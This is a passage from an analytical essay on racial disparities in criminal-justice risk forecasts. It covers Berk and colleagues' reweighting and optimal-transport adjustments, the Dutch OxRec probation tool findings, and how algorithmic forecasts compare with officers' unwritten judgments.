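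They trained the model only on white defendants, so that it could not learn anything from the way police and courts treat Black people. They left out race, zip code, employment, juvenile records and minor offences, and aimed for a cost ratio of 8 to 1. These are the results for the test data, with percentages calculated from the published counts where the paper's own summaries differ from them:

| | White | Black | Black, reweighted |
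|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for violence | 7.5% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Forecast to be arrested for violence | 28% | 41% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 38% | 26% |
| Violent arrests missed | 44% | 36% | 47% |
| Forecasts of violence that were wrong | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| Forecasts of no violence that were wrong | 5% | 7% | 6% |

The first two columns show the same pattern as the invented example. The forecasts were about equally reliable for both groups, but among defendants who had no violent arrest, Black defendants were one and a half times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Training the model on white defendants did not prevent this, because the model rated people as higher risk if they were young or had faced their first adult charge early, which was true of more of the Black defendants.

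For the last column, Berk and Kuchibhotla gave Black defendants more weight the more their records resembled those of white defendants. If people with a certain record are white with probability *p*, each Black defendant with that record gets a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The weight is 1 if half of the people with that record are white, and 3 if three-quarters are.

The reweighted figures nearly match those for white defendants, which supports the view that the disparity came from differences in the records. But the weighting changes only the table. Every Black defendant keeps the original forecast, which for 41% of them is a forecast of violence. Berk and Kuchibhotla call the weighting "a diagnostic procedure not a remedy". They argue that prediction sets solve the problem, because the cutoffs for the sets are almost the same with and without the weights. That does not follow, since people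 with higher risk scores will still get different sets from the same cutoffs.

### Changing the records themselves

A later version of the project does change the forecasts. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) replace each Black defendant's record with a similar one from the white population before it enters the model. In their illustration, an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might get the record of a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. The method, optimal transport, pairs records to make the two groups' records alike with the smallest possible total change.

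The result was close to equal treatment. At 95% coverage, 58% of white defendants and 54% of Black defendants got a prediction set containing only "no violence", and 3% of each group got only "violence". The gap arose because the researchers had to approximate the method for new cases.

If arrest patterns stay as they are, the method will understate Black defendants' chance of arrest, and tuning cannot fix this. Berk and Kuchibhotla accept this for their own approach, which treats people with the same record as equally likely to be arrested whatever their race. They call that assumption implausible in practice and describe the forecasts as a projection into a fair world. The later paper adds that historical arrests cannot show what fair policing would have recorded, so nobody can use them to test whether the adjusted forecasts are right.

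The findings of Fogliato and colleagues weaken this defence for violent crime. If police are less likely to make an arrest when a Black person commits a reported assault or robbery, heavier policing alone does not explain the higher rate of violent arrests among Black defendants. Adjusting to remove that difference could leave more victims unprotected, and in those data at least four fifths of the victims of assaults by Black offenders were also Black. The case for adjustment is stronger for drug offences, where police are probably more likely to arrest Black offenders.

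Berk and his co-authors also argue that the change makes Black defendants as a group better off and leaves white defendants no worse off, since their forecasts stay the same. The second claim would often be false in a probation department. Philadelphia could supervise only about 15% of its clients closely. If fewer Black clients qualified and the department filled the vacant places, it would supervise some white clients more closely than before.

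The method also faces legal obstacles because it uses race openly. Two people with identical records can get different forecasts because one is Black and the other is white. The researchers think the method might survive a challenge under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but no court has settled the question.

### Evidence from probation and parole tools

Less evidence on race comes from supervision tools themselves. The Georgia parole contest compared false positive rates for Black and white people only at a 50% cutoff, so its results are weak evidence about the gap at a lower cutoff.

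In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec, the Dutch probation service's risk tool, might lead to ethnic profiling. The service judged that the tool did not discriminate, so it took no steps to measure, prevent or reduce discrimination. In 2025 the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that two of the tool's inputs, neighbourhood and income, could disadvantage people with a migration background. The Netherlands' human rights institute considers such inputs unlawful without additional safeguards, and the service had none.

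According to DutchNews.nl, an official said there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. But even if income helps to predict reoffending, using it can put people from one ethnic group at a disadvantage. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show by how much. The service removed migration background from the model, but that does not show the size of any disadvantage.

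### Current practice has the same defects

Berk and colleagues insist that forecasts should be compared with current practice, not with perfection. Officers and judges read the same arrest records that forecasts use. They never see how the people they lock up would have behaved if released, and their impressions may date from years when the law and the police were different. If an agency drops its forecast, someone will still weigh the arrests, but by an unwritten rule. A forecast at least lets outsiders calculate false positive rates for each group, which they cannot do for predictions that officers never recorded.

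By contrast, the legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom Berk and colleagues quote, argues that risk assessments will widen racial disparities because they rely on facts associated with race, and that using them sends certain groups the message that the state considers them dangerous. A formula also applies its errors to everyone. Some officers may discount a drug arrest from a heavily policed street, but a model gives it the same weight in every case, and the resulting percentage looks like a measurement. Being able to inspect a formula helps only if someone does so. OxRec, for example, ran with swapped formulas for seven years.

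Both arguments hold, and how much the entrenched errors matter depends largely on what the agency does to the people it flags. Suppose a probation department flagged 41% of its Black clients and 28% of its white clients, as in the arraignment study, and gave them all the intensive supervision that Philadelphia tested. For every 1,000 clients in each group, 130 more Black clients than white clients would be under intensive supervision. At the trial's rates, about 16 more of those 130 would spend time in jail than under ordinary supervision, with no detectable fall in new charges. The jail stays would then raise their forecast risk in a model like Philadelphia's. If the department instead offered flagged clients therapy under ordinary supervision, the same disparity in forecasts would do much less harm.
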